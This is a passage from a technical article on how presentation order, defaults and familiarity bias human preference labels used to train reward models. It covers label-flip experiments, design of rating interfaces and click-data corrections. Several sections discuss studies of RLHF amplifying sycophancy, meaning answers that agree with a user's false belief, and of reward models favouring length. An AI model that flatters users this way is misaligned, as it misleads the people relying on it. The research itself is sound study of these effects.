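If γ depends on length, the reward model can even rank responses in the wrong order. For example, suppose a long response A has a true score of 1.6 and two short ones, B and C, have scores of 1.5 and 0. Raters skim long responses, so γ is 1.5 in any pair that includes A and zero when both responses are short. With random order, A beats B 51.5% of the time and C 74.1% of the time, while B beats C 81.8% of the time. A's average win rate is 62.8% and B's is 65.1%, so the reward model ranks B above A even though A is better and wins their direct comparison.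 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in general, and that the ranking is correct when the hidden influences vary in the same way for every response, which is not the case here because A is long.

The cause of a position effect matters as well as its size. In Copilot Arena, the top completion won 82% of votes. If that comes from a constant push of 1.5 toward the top completion, the reward model learns 60% of the gap between near-tied completions. If programmers instead accept the top completion out of habit in 64% of votes, only the other 36% depend on the code, and the model learns 36% of that gap. Even a completion that every attentive programmer prefers would then win only 68% of the time, so the model could never learn a gap above 0.75.

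### Confounded order puts the bias into the score

Suppose a new model's responses are better than the old model's by 0.2, and the first slot is worth 0.3. The result of the comparison depends on how the team arranges the screen:

| Arrangement | New model's share of wins | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 55.0% | +0.20 |
| Random order | 54.9% | +0.20 |
| Old model always first | 47.5% | −0.10 |
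| New model always first | 62.2% | +0.50 |

With random order, the new model loses a tenth of a percentage point. If the old model always comes first, the new model appears worse, and the learned gap between the two models includes the whole order effect of 0.3.

A pointwise reward model can learn this bias without slot information, because it can recognise the old model's writing. If the old model often uses bullet points and a cheerful opening, the reward model will learn to score those features higher because of wins that were due to the first slot. It will then score them higher in responses that no rater has seen, including those from other models.

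Partial confounding causes a smaller error. If the old model comes first in 60% of pairs, the new one wins 53.4% of the time instead of 54.9%. The old model would have to come first in 83% of pairs for the two to look equal.

Order can also be confounded with features other than the source model. If a screen shows responses in the order they finish generating, shorter responses will tend to come first. A recency effect would then lead labellers to favour the longer responses, and the reward model would learn to favour length. The recency effect would not teach it this preference if both responses were sampled from one model and shuffled at random, because position would then be unrelated to length.

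The reward model may also exaggerate a small skew in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several stylistic biases in reward models to imbalances between the chosen and rejected responses they were trained on, and concludes that standard training magnifies subtle artefacts. Those artefacts did not necessarily come from presentation order, but a reward model cannot distinguish a stylistic imbalance caused by presentation order from one caused by raters' tastes.

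### Defaults and familiarity under random order

A default tied to a fixed position acts like an order effect. If Tab always accepts the top response and the order is random, each response is the default half the time, and the reward model learns smaller reward gaps between responses.

A default can also be tied to a response rather than to a position on the screen. If an earlier reward model pre-selects the response it scores higher, that response is pre-selected wherever it appears, so randomizing the order does not keep the earlier model's biases out of the next one.

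Familiarity bias also comes from the text of a response, not its position. If raters' familiarity with the old model's style adds 0.3 to its log-odds, a new model that is better by 0.2 log-odds wins 47.5% of comparisons in either position. This is the same wrong result as in the confounded case, and swapping the responses does not correct it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a preference of this kind for typical text. They used Nvidia's original HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured each response's typicality by the probability that a language model without preference training assigned to its words. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality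 was 0.57 using one language model and 0.65 using another (p < 10⁻¹⁴ for both).

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a bias independent of true quality, but equally correct responses can differ in quality. Ordinary phrasing may be easier to follow, which is a good reason to call a response more helpful. Preferring conventional writing is also different from preferring the current model, but randomizing the order of responses would remove neither preference from the labels.

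### Choices that raters did not recognise as swapped

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports two sets of experiments that bear on how much label error a reward model can tolerate. The first tested people for choice blindness, a failure to notice that your choice has been swapped for the option you rejected. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset, shown side by side in random order. After some choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to write why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it.

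Raters failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 raters reported none. One rater had chosen a response that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

Some raters probably noticed swaps that they didn't report. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the rater wrote that the response was the wrong one, and some raters who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the written reason fitted the response the rater had originally chosen, so the rater may have been writing from memory without rereading the page. The reason fitted the substitute in 21% of trials and was too vague to tell in another 35.5%. AI models did the first coding of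 the reasons.

The 91% figure suggests that a written reason is a weak check on a label, since people will often justify a choice they did not make. It does not measure an order effect, and it is not an error rate for preference labels, because nothing in the experiment shows that the raters' original choices were wrong. Wu also found that these raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is better evidence that many labels on such pairs are unstable.

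### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the second set of experiments, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs in the Anthropic data. Before training, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses fell much faster than accuracy. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Over the same range, the smaller model's accuracy barely moved:

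| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50%, the labels carry no information about which response people preferred, and accuracy was at chance.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The gap at a near-tie is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, but the better response still wins more than half the time as long as ε is below 50%. Random flips therefore do the same kind of damage as an order effect under random order, and accuracy is a poor test for either. The formula predicts that near-ties lose half their gap at 25% flips, which lies between Wu's two results. It does not explain why flips affected the larger model less. Wu suggests that capacity helps and notes that commercial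 reward models are larger than both of these.

The flipped labels also made the reward model rely more on superficial features. When half the labels were flipped, the rank correlation between a response's score and its length reached 0.39 in the smaller model, so the model tended to score longer responses higher even though it was trained on noise.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Flipping the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, but flipping those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. After the narrow-margin flips, the smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the wide-margin flips and 44% after random flips of half the dataset. This is worrying because people make more mistakes on close calls, as Wang and colleagues point out when they argue for giving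 strong preferences more weight in training.

The result is also puzzling. If two responses are exactly tied, flipping their labels changes nothing on average, whereas reversing an obvious verdict should do a lot of harm. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to learning. Correctly labelled near-ties do get more weight in the loss than correctly labelled easy pairs, but an easy pair with a flipped label gets more weight still. The pairs with narrow margins may have been hard for a reward model to rank without being near-ties for people. The finding needs repeating on other datasets before anyone uses it to estimate the harm from order effects.

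Finally, Wu tested how the damaged reward models would affect a chatbot's answers, using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the picks. When that clean model also made the picks, they scored 0.335 higher than a random response. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and was about zero at 50%. Yet every damaged model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The 0.335 overstates the clean model's gain because that model scored its own picks, but this doesn't affect the trend across the damaged models.

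### What the flip rates mean for order effects

An order effect changes a label when the rater would have picked one response on its merits but picks the other because of its slot. When two responses are exactly tied, this happens to a share σ(γ) − ½ of labels, which is 2.5% when γ is 0.1. By this count, γ would have to be about 0.7 to reach the 16% at which Wu's smaller model lost half its margin, and about 1.6 to reach the 33% at which the larger model did.

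Even this count overstates the harm under random order. The slot changes a label only when the rater was close to undecided, and such labels carry little information about which response is better. Random flips also reverse firm verdicts, which carry more. Setting the two shrinkage factors equal, 1 − 2ε = sech²(γ/2), gives the random flip rate that does the same damage at near-ties:

| Order effect γ | Near-tie labels that order changes | Random flip rate with the same effect on near-ties |
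|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 1 | 23% | 11% |
| 1.6 | 33% | 22% |

γ would have to be about 1.3 to match random flips of 16%, and about 2.2 to match flips of 33%. Copilot Arena's 1.5 is the only measurement of people choosing between AI responses that falls in that range, and it includes the effect of the easier key.

Wu's random flips were artificial and had no connection to the text. They are a fair model of random order but much too mild a model of confounded order, where the errors all favour one kind of response. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that depend on response length, also on the Anthropic data. A model trained with direct preference optimisation identified the preferred response 63.3% of the time with no flips and 62.3% with 10% random flips. With 10% length-dependent flips, its accuracy was 51.7%, barely better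 than guessing. The figures at higher flip rates do not fall steadily, so they are quite noisy, but at every rate accuracy was four to eleven points lower with length-dependent flips than with random ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also makes flips depend on features such as length, and reports that accuracy falls sharply as they become more common.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on Nvidia's seven-point preference scale and deliberately damaged the labels. Replacing half of them with random ones cut the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.757. Moving every label by one point had no lasting effect (0.846). The paper calls this "systematic shift noise", but each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors cancelled. An order bias would push every label towards the same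 slot, which the experiment did not test.

### How policy training amplifies a shared bias

Policy training, which trains the language model against the reward model, can turn a small error in scores into a large change in behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a worked example. If a bias moves the probability of preferring one response from 50% to 53%, the reward gap moves by 0.12. In the ideal case, policy training then multiplies the model's odds of producing that response over the other by exp(0.12 / λ), which is a factor of 3.3 for an illustrative λ of 0.1.

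The same formula applies to the old and new models in the earlier case. Suppose a language model starts out using each style half the time, the only difference in score is between the styles, and λ is again 0.1:

| Labels used for the reward model | Learned advantage of the new style | New style's share after policy training |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | +0.20 | 88% |
| Random order | +0.20 | 88% |
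| Old model always first | −0.10 | 27% |

The labels differed by about seven percentage points between random and confounded order, but the trained models differed by about 61. A larger λ would reduce the difference, but the models would also learn less from the raters' real preferences.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition for this kind of amplification. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the first part of their theory covers any feature that a response can have or lack. For a single prompt, the change in how often the feature appears is

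p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is its frequency in the starting model, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(score / λ) among responses with and without the feature, and Z is the average among all responses. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When λ is large, this comes down to whether responses with the feature have a higher average score. When λ is small, a few responses with very high scores can decide the outcome, so a feature with a lower average score can still spread. A feature that the starting model never produces, or always produces, cannot change in frequency.

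They then traced the gap in average scores back to the raters. The relevant quantity is the log-odds that raters prefer the response with the feature, averaged over all pairs in which only one response has it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model favours the feature on average exactly when this quantity is positive. It can be negative even when a majority of raters favour the feature in most pairs, because a few strong preferences against the feature can outweigh many weak ones for it. A shared liking for the current model's layout would directly raise the average for that layout. An order effect would shift the average in a consistent direction only if responses with that layout appeared more often in one slot than the other.

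For each of a set of factual questions, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiments started from finished reward models, so they support the claim that the scores affect behaviour but do not establish that biased raters caused the scores.

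Zhang and colleagues show that the same formula amplifies a preference for typical text. If raters add α times the log of a response's starting probability to its true score, the trained model raises that starting probability to the power 1 + α/λ. With a power of 2, a response that began twice as common as an equally good alternative ends up four times as common. The weights they measured, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly as α because they apply to the average log-probability per word fragment, not to that of the whole response. Still, when many answers are equally good, a slight preference for the conventional one is enough to crowd out the rest.

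### When more labels help

More labels help when the errors aren't consistently related to the text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested 300,000 simulated comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from those a noiseless rater would have given.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a pattern of improvement for noiseless labels that also held for these noisy ones, though less closely, probably because the noise needs more comparisons to average out. These errors came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, in which the worse response sometimes wins, so they did not shrink the gaps as Wu's extra flips did.

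Under random order, more labels can make up for the information that an order effect removes. They don't restore the original size of the gap, but they do make it easier to tell which response is better. The number needed to distinguish a near-tie from an exact tie grows with the inverse square of the shrinkage factor:

| Position effect, with random order | Labels needed, compared with no effect |
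|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 1.005 times as many |
| γ = 0.5 | 1.13 times |
| γ = 1 | 1.6 times |
| γ = 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 64% of votes made by habit | 7.7 times |

When order is confounded with which model is shown, more labels make the wrong conclusion more certain. In the case where the old model always comes first, the new model is better but has only a 47.5% chance of winning each comparison. It would still win a majority of 100 labels about 27% of the time, but that chance falls to about 5% with 1,000 labels and almost zero with 10,000.

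Adding raters helps if their habits offset each other, but not if they share a habit or all know the same incumbent model. Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar mistakes, so a large workforce can give less information than its size suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters give only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels. But even 1,000 independent raters would reproduce a bias they all share, so a team with that problem gains more from changing the labelling screen than from hiring more people.

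## Designing comparisons that limit the bias

Randomising the order of every pair takes almost no effort and stops position from favouring any one model. It does not remove the effects of a pre-selected answer, a familiar style or raters who skip the reading. A team therefore also has to decide what raters see, how they answer and whether they can declare a tie. Few researchers have tested these choices on preference labels, so much of the evidence comes from studies of food tasting and search engines.

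### The order of two responses

The software should randomize the order separately for every pair, not once per batch or once per rater. This is enough in a large dataset: over 10,000 pairs, the old model will come first 50% of the time, give or take a percentage point. In small groups of pairs, chance can leave a real imbalance. With eight pairs, there is a 29% chance that one of the two models comes first at least six times. If the models are equally good and appearing first adds 0.3 to the log-odds of being chosen, a model that comes first in six of the eight pairs will get 54% of the votes on average.

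Exact counterbalancing prevents this. In the example below, two raters label the same eight pairs. Each pair contains one response from the old model and one from the new.

| Pair | Topic | Rater 1 sees first | Rater 2 sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Old | New |
| 2 | Code | New | Old |
| 3 | Code | New | Old |
| 4 | Code | Old | New |
| 5 | General | New | Old |
| 6 | General | Old | New |
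| 7 | General | Old | New |
| 8 | General | New | Old |

To make this list, the software randomly orders two "old first" and two "new first" entries for each topic, then gives the second rater the opposite order for each pair. Each model therefore comes first equally often for each rater, within each topic, and across the two ratings of each pair.

With three or more models, the team should balance the order within each pair of models. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Each model comes first in half its comparisons, but order still distorts every head-to-head result. When both responses come from the same model, the team can't balance by model, but it can still put the longer response first half the time.

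Counterbalancing leaves the learned gaps slightly too small, as random order does, and it has no effect on a preference for familiar writing.

### Ranking four or more responses

Position effects are harder to predict in longer lists. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines one at a time and choose a favourite. Pacific Standard's *First and Last Competitors Have the Edge* reports that every sample was the same Riesling. The first wine had a large advantage at every length. With two wines, people chose it about 70% of the time, according to a passage Bownds (2009) quotes. In sets of four and five, people who knew about wine also favoured the last one.

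The researchers suggest that knowledgeable tasters compared each new wine with their current favourite. If the new wine wins 30% of the time, five identical wines will end up as the favourite 24%, 10%, 15%, 21% and 30% of the time, in order of tasting. A bias towards the current favourite therefore helps the first option when there are two, but the last when there are five. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky*, by Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, also reports that the last whisky got the highest ratings in 136 real tastings of seven whiskies, although hosts may sometimes save a good bottle for the end.

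A team that collects rankings can use a balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which each response appears once in every place and comes directly after each other response once. For four responses, it needs only four orders:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each response also comes before each of the others in exactly two of the four orders. This matters because developers split a ranking of four into six pairs. Simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also puts every response in every position, but A comes before B in three of the four orders, so order bias would still favour one of them when they are compared.

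The software should use the four orders equally often and shuffle which model gets which letter. With an odd number of responses, the standard method needs two Latin squares, so five responses take ten orders. In a large dataset, randomly shuffling the responses for every ranking gives nearly the same balance with less planning. With either method, raters may still read the fourth response less carefully than the first.

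### One rater or two for the two orders

If a team shows both orders of a pair, either to the same rater or to different raters, position favours neither response on average. But this takes two labels per pair, so the same budget covers half as many prompts. For most training data, one label per pair in random order is a better use of money.

Showing both orders to the same rater makes that rater's choices easier to interpret, because differences in taste between people don't affect the comparison. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares ways of repeating product tests with the same taster, partly because people who can't tell two products apart choose by chance. Suppose a rater sees a pair four times, twice in each order. She will pick the same response all four times one time in eight if she guesses at random, and never if she always picks the left-hand response.

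A rater who sees the same pair in both orders may remember her first verdict and repeat it, because paragraphs are easy to recognise. Her labels will then look more consistent than her judgement is. The team should therefore separate the two showings by days and many other pairs, or show the second order to a different rater. Repeating a small share of pairs is enough, since repeats are mainly useful for measuring the bias.

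### Side by side or one after the other

Showing both responses at once lets the rater compare them directly instead of relying on memory. Sequential display has produced clear order effects, but in different directions. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, raters gave higher scores to the second of two spoken responses, whereas the wine drinkers preferred the first of two samples 70% of the time, which corresponds to a γ of 0.85. However, taste may fade or linger in ways that text does not.

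Side-by-side display is the safer choice for text, provided the software shows neither response until both are complete. Otherwise the faster response, often the shorter one, always appears first. Side-by-side display does not guarantee that the rater reads both responses. If they don't fit on one screen, she still has to compare what she sees with what she remembers.

Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, combined separate and side-by-side displays. Ten volunteers saw each of two charts alone and rated it for readability, precision and appearance. They then saw the charts side by side and chose one or "Equal Preference". This makes it harder to choose without looking at both charts, but each pair took an average of 148 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about 410 hours. The study had no group that skipped the separate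 ratings, so its results can't establish that those ratings reduce order effects. A team that copies this design should randomise which chart is rated first and, independently, which chart appears on the left in the comparison, so that it can distinguish the effects of order and side.

### Equal effort and no starting value

Every answer should require the same number of clicks or use equally easy keys. The form should start with nothing selected and block submission until the rater chooses. If it includes a prompt for a reason, the prompt should appear after every answer, including a tie. These changes remove the default effect that comes from effort, but they slow rating somewhat. They don't remove the order effect, and a rater in a hurry can still click the nearest button.

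If a form asks why a response won, the order of the listed reasons can also affect the answers. Castura (2009), in *Do panellists donkey vote in sensory Choose-All-That-Apply questions?*, found that food tasters ticked a description more often when it came first in its list, by 5.9 percentage points for appearance, 2.6 for flavour and 2.8 for texture. The software should therefore shuffle the reasons too.

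A row of buttons is better than a slider because it has no starting position. If the team needs a fine scale, it can hide the slider's handle until the rater clicks on the line. Liu and Conrad found that hiding the handle made more people skip questions with 101-point scales, so the form should require a click and offer a separate way to decline.

### Hidden model names

Hiding model names is easy and removes the part of the incumbency effect that comes from reputation or loyalty, but raters may still prefer a familiar style. The software should also hide logos, "new" badges and sentences that identify the model. Rewriting both responses into the same layout would hide more, but raters would then judge text that users will never see.

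A team could measure how much a name matters by borrowing a design from Durkin, Kashima and Wakefield, who gave 75 smokers two identical cigarettes, one with the brand name shown and one with it masked, so that the name was the only intended difference. With AI responses, one group of raters would have to see the named version and another group the unnamed version, because anyone shown both would notice that the texts were identical.

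Even neutral labels could influence raters, since "Response 1" may sound better than "Response 2". In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) checked whether tasters favoured the sample with the higher code number and found no clear effect. They still recommend using two sets of codes, because other researchers have reported such an effect.

### Whether to allow ties

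Without a tie button, undecided raters have to guess, and their guesses may lean towards one position. A tie button lets them avoid guessing, but they may also press it to escape a difficult comparison. Current practice is divided. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so rules out ties. In food testing, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* also permits both forced choice and a "no preference" option.

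Food researchers have studied undecided people by giving them two identical samples and asking which they prefer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) did this with crisps, orange juice and biscuits in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, and most people claimed to prefer one sample even though they could answer "no preference". People showed slightly fewer false preferences when they instead rated how much they liked each sample.

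Hasegawa and colleagues gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people six pairs of samples to compare, including three pairs of identical grapefruit juices. Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and Japanese participants 9%. A tie button may therefore record only a small part of people's indecision, and how often they press it depends on who they are as well as on how close the options are. A developer who compares tie rates between languages could mistake a difference in people's answering habits for a difference between models.

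These false preferences did not clearly favour either position, which suggests that forced guesses may often be noise. However, the identical pairs produced only about 740 stated preferences, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias of three percentage points.

The wording of the task strongly affects whether people report a preference between identical samples. Asking which juice someone prefers implies that the juices differ. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, note that when consumers are screened with identical samples to select those who respond only to the product, usually only about 20% to 35% pass by reporting no preference. When the instructions and questions implied instead that the samples were the same, 80% to 90% passed. The new wording may also have discouraged people from reporting slight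 but real preferences, and a test with identical samples can't show whether it did. For preference labels, a sensible compromise is to tell raters that some pairs will be equally good, without suggesting how many.

#### What a tie costs

Whether allowing ties wastes information depends on how undecided raters would have answered if forced to choose. Suppose raters are undecided on 30% of labels, and the team discards ties. If their forced answers would have been pure guesses, a forced-choice screen needs 1.43 times as many labels as a screen with ties to identify the better response with the same confidence. If their forced answers would have been as informative as other raters' answers, the screen with ties needs 1.43 times as many. The two designs are equally efficient when undecided raters lean towards the better response a little under half as strongly as other raters do.

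People can also choose "no preference" for different reasons. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 100 consumers compared drinks with slightly different amounts of sugar and potato chips with slightly different amounts of salt. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference", and they included some who could tell the samples apart and some who could not. Either kind of tie is evidence of a small reward gap, but "I can't judge this" is not, because a rater who doesn't understand a proof may be comparing a correct response with a wrong one.

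#### Evidence from six interfaces

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues tested what happens when people can't declare a tie. Their 360 participants gave feedback to a system that adjusted either text summaries or photo colours to suit them. Each person used one of six interfaces, which showed one option at a time (pointwise), two (pairwise) or several (listwise). All six had an "I don't know" option.

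In the text task, people who had to rank summaries without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could rank summaries equally, according to the researchers' model. The photo task showed no clear difference between the two interfaces. The text result suggests that people may choose the closest available answer when a form doesn't offer the one they mean. This supports having separate buttons for "about equal" and "can't judge".

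Ou and colleagues found that allowing ties in a ranking had no clear effect on speed, satisfaction or the quality of the final result, though only 30 people used each interface per task. The pairwise interface was the quickest per screen, but the listwise ones took no longer per option. The researchers recommend a ranking that also records how far apart the options are, and advise against single sliders for repeated judgements, partly because a handle in the middle can mean either "equal" or "I don't know". They did not measure position effects, so the study doesn't show whether a tie button reduces them.

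#### A middle course

According to Compusense's *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, the 1998 version of that guide had interviewers ask a forced-choice question but accept "no preference" from people who volunteered it. A labelling form can do something similar by having people choose the better response, then say whether the difference was clear or slight, or whether they guessed. This keeps any information in the guesses and lets the team later count them as choices, treat them as ties or discard them. However, it adds a second click to every label, and people don't always know when they are guessing.

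This two-step form suits pairs sampled from a single model, where near-ties are common. A plain tie button is enough when the responses differ more, or when the raters are unpaid users who won't answer a second question.

### Choices made by live users

A company can't ask its users to work through a counterbalanced list, but it can randomise what they see. For two decades, search engines have faced the problem that people click on results near the top even when better ones are below. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) describes a study in which researchers swapped Google's top two results. In 36 cases, experts judged the result now in second place to be more relevant, but users clicked the top result in 12 of those cases and the second in 9.

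Treating each click as a preference for the clicked result over those the user skipped above it produces only preferences that contradict the displayed order. A system trained on them therefore tends to reverse its own ranking.

Radlinski and Joachims's method, FairPairs, avoids this by swapping neighbours. For each search, the software

1. randomly groups the results as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, or as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on;
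2. swaps the two results in each group with a probability of 50%;
3. counts a click on the lower result of a group as a vote for it over the one above.

One way to limit position bias in click data is to swap pairs of neighbouring results half the time and count a click as a vote only when it is on the lower result. People usually read downwards, so someone who clicks the lower result has probably seen the one above it. Each result is in the lower position equally often, so position reduces both vote counts equally. No result moves more than one place, so users hardly notice the swaps.

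Inverse-propensity weighting leaves the order alone and corrects the clicks afterwards. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, give each click a weight of

1 / p, where p is the probability that a user looks at that position.

Suppose users always look at the top result and look at the second one half the time. Of those who look at result A, 10% click on it, compared with 16% for result B. The table shows how the two methods handle this case over 1,000 searches.

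| Method | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks, A always on top | 100 clicks | 80 clicks | A |
| FairPairs, each result below in 500 searches | 25 lower clicks | 40 lower clicks | B |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, A always on top | 100 × 1 = 100 | 80 × 2 = 160 | B |

#### How well they work

Radlinski and Joachims tested FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for scientific papers, covering 44,399 queries. They had no expert ratings, so they sometimes moved the fiftieth result into the top eight, assuming it was usually less relevant. When the moved result was the lower one in a pair, users clicked it less often than an original top result in the same position. The difference was statistically significant for the first five of the eight positions.

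FairPairs assumes that clicks depend on a document's relevance and not on which document it is. Radlinski and Joachims point out that this assumption can fail if users skip a document because they already know it. The method therefore corrects for order but not for familiarity.

Joachims and colleagues estimated p by swapping the top result with one from a random place among the first 21, for seven days. They divided a document's click rate in its new place by the same document's rate at the top, which gave p for that place relative to the top. The smallest value was about 0.12, so a click in that place counted more than eight times as much as a click at the top. In a live test, the ranking trained on weighted clicks won 95 comparisons against the one trained on unweighted clicks, lost 60 and tied 102.

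Large weights make the results unstable, because a few stray clicks can have a large effect. In simulations, unweighted training did better when data were scarce. Clipping, which sets a minimum value for p, reduced the problem but reintroduced some bias. Overestimating a small p did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with less encouraging results. It used logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which has released data on 1.2 billion searches. The logs showed a clear position bias, and standard corrections improved click prediction. But the corrections did not reliably improve rankings as judged by experts, and the choice of training loss and input features made a bigger difference. Users and experts may value different things, so the corrected clicks were not necessarily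 wrong, but a team can't assume that a correction will improve its model.

#### Using them for AI responses

With two AI responses in random order, FairPairs amounts to comparing how often each model wins from the second slot. This explains why one might keep only accepted bottom suggestions from Copilot Arena, because the better model still gets more of those votes if each model appears at the bottom equally often. However, the method exaggerates small gaps by a factor of 2σ(γ) if the first slot adds a constant γ to the log-odds of winning. At Copilot Arena's γ of 1.5, a reward model trained on these votes would learn about 1.6 times the true gap between near-ties, compared with 0.6 times if it used every vote.

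Inverse-propensity weighting is harder to transfer. Its simplest version assumes that whether people look at the second position doesn't depend on what is in the first. A programmer who reads the second completion only if the first doesn't work breaks that assumption. A team would need a more detailed model of how people read, so randomising the order is the better starting point.

### Warning and training raters

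Warning raters about position bias takes little effort, but there is no direct evidence that it works on preference labels. It may not work, because people can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice, and nearly everyone in the stocking experiment denied that position could have influenced their choice. A warning may also make things worse. If raters hear that people favour the left-hand response, some may pick the right-hand one whenever they are unsure, and the direction of the bias for two texts on one screen isn't known anyway.

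The best evidence that instructions can help comes from Xia and colleagues, who greatly reduced false preferences by changing the wording. But the new wording changed what participants thought the researchers expected, and did not require them to notice a bias in themselves. It is therefore safer to tell raters a plain fact about the task, which is that the software chooses the order at random, so position is unrelated to quality. This should help if raters have been treating the top slot as a recommendation, as Burghardt and colleagues suspected of workers who saw answers sorted by score. A team can test the message by giving it to a random half of its raters.

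Expertise does not reliably protect people from order effects. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that expert judges in blind tastings on the television show *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish they tasted. In the wine experiment, knowledgeable tasters had an extra bias towards the last wine in long sequences. But telephone respondents with more education were less affected by the order of the answers. None of these studies trained people and then measured the change, so they are weak evidence about training. Training can still improve labels by helping raters recognise real differences, which leaves fewer pairs undecided, but it should not replace random order.

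### Logging what was shown where

None of these precautions can be checked later unless the software records the screen. For every label, it should store

- the position of each response, and the order in time if they appeared one after the other;
- the model and version behind each response, even though the rater can't see them;
- the key or button for each answer, any pre-selected answer and any starting value;
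- the answers on offer, including ties, and the version of the instructions;
- the rater, the time taken and the number of pairs already labelled in that session;
- whether both responses fitted on the screen, or how far the rater scrolled.

The team should record the position in which the rater saw each response in its own column, because the software may later rearrange the responses into "A" and "B" or "chosen" and "rejected". It should also record the pairs that raters skipped. If raters skip more often when one model is on top, the remaining labels are no longer balanced by position. Records of individual raters need the usual privacy protections.

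### Checklist

Before collecting labels:

- Randomise the order separately for every pair, and balance it exactly within small groups of source, rater and topic.
- For rankings, use a balanced Latin square or a new shuffle each time.
- Display both texts together, after both are complete.
- Start with no answer selected, and make every answer equally easy to give.
- Remove model names, badges and other clues to the source.
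- Offer "about equal" and "can't judge" as separate answers, or ask for a choice and then whether it was a guess.
- Tell raters that the order is random and that some responses may be equally good.
- Set aside a small share of pairs for repeats in the opposite order.

After the first few hundred labels:

- Confirm from the log that each model came first about half the time, for each topic and rater.
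- Compare the rates of ties, skips and very fast answers between raters.
- Look for any answer that takes longer to give than the others, and fix the form before collecting more.

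## Estimating and correcting the bias in collected labels

A team that recorded where each response appeared can estimate the order effect from its labels and remove most of it during training. This works only if position varied separately from the source of the responses.

### The share of wins in the first slot

The simplest estimate of position bias is the share of comparisons that the first response won. If the software randomised the order of every pair, better responses come first about as often as second, so any share other than 50% is due to chance or to position, including any default tied to the slot, such as a key that is easier to press. Some models can appear far more often than others without distorting the estimate, as long as each is equally likely to come first or second.

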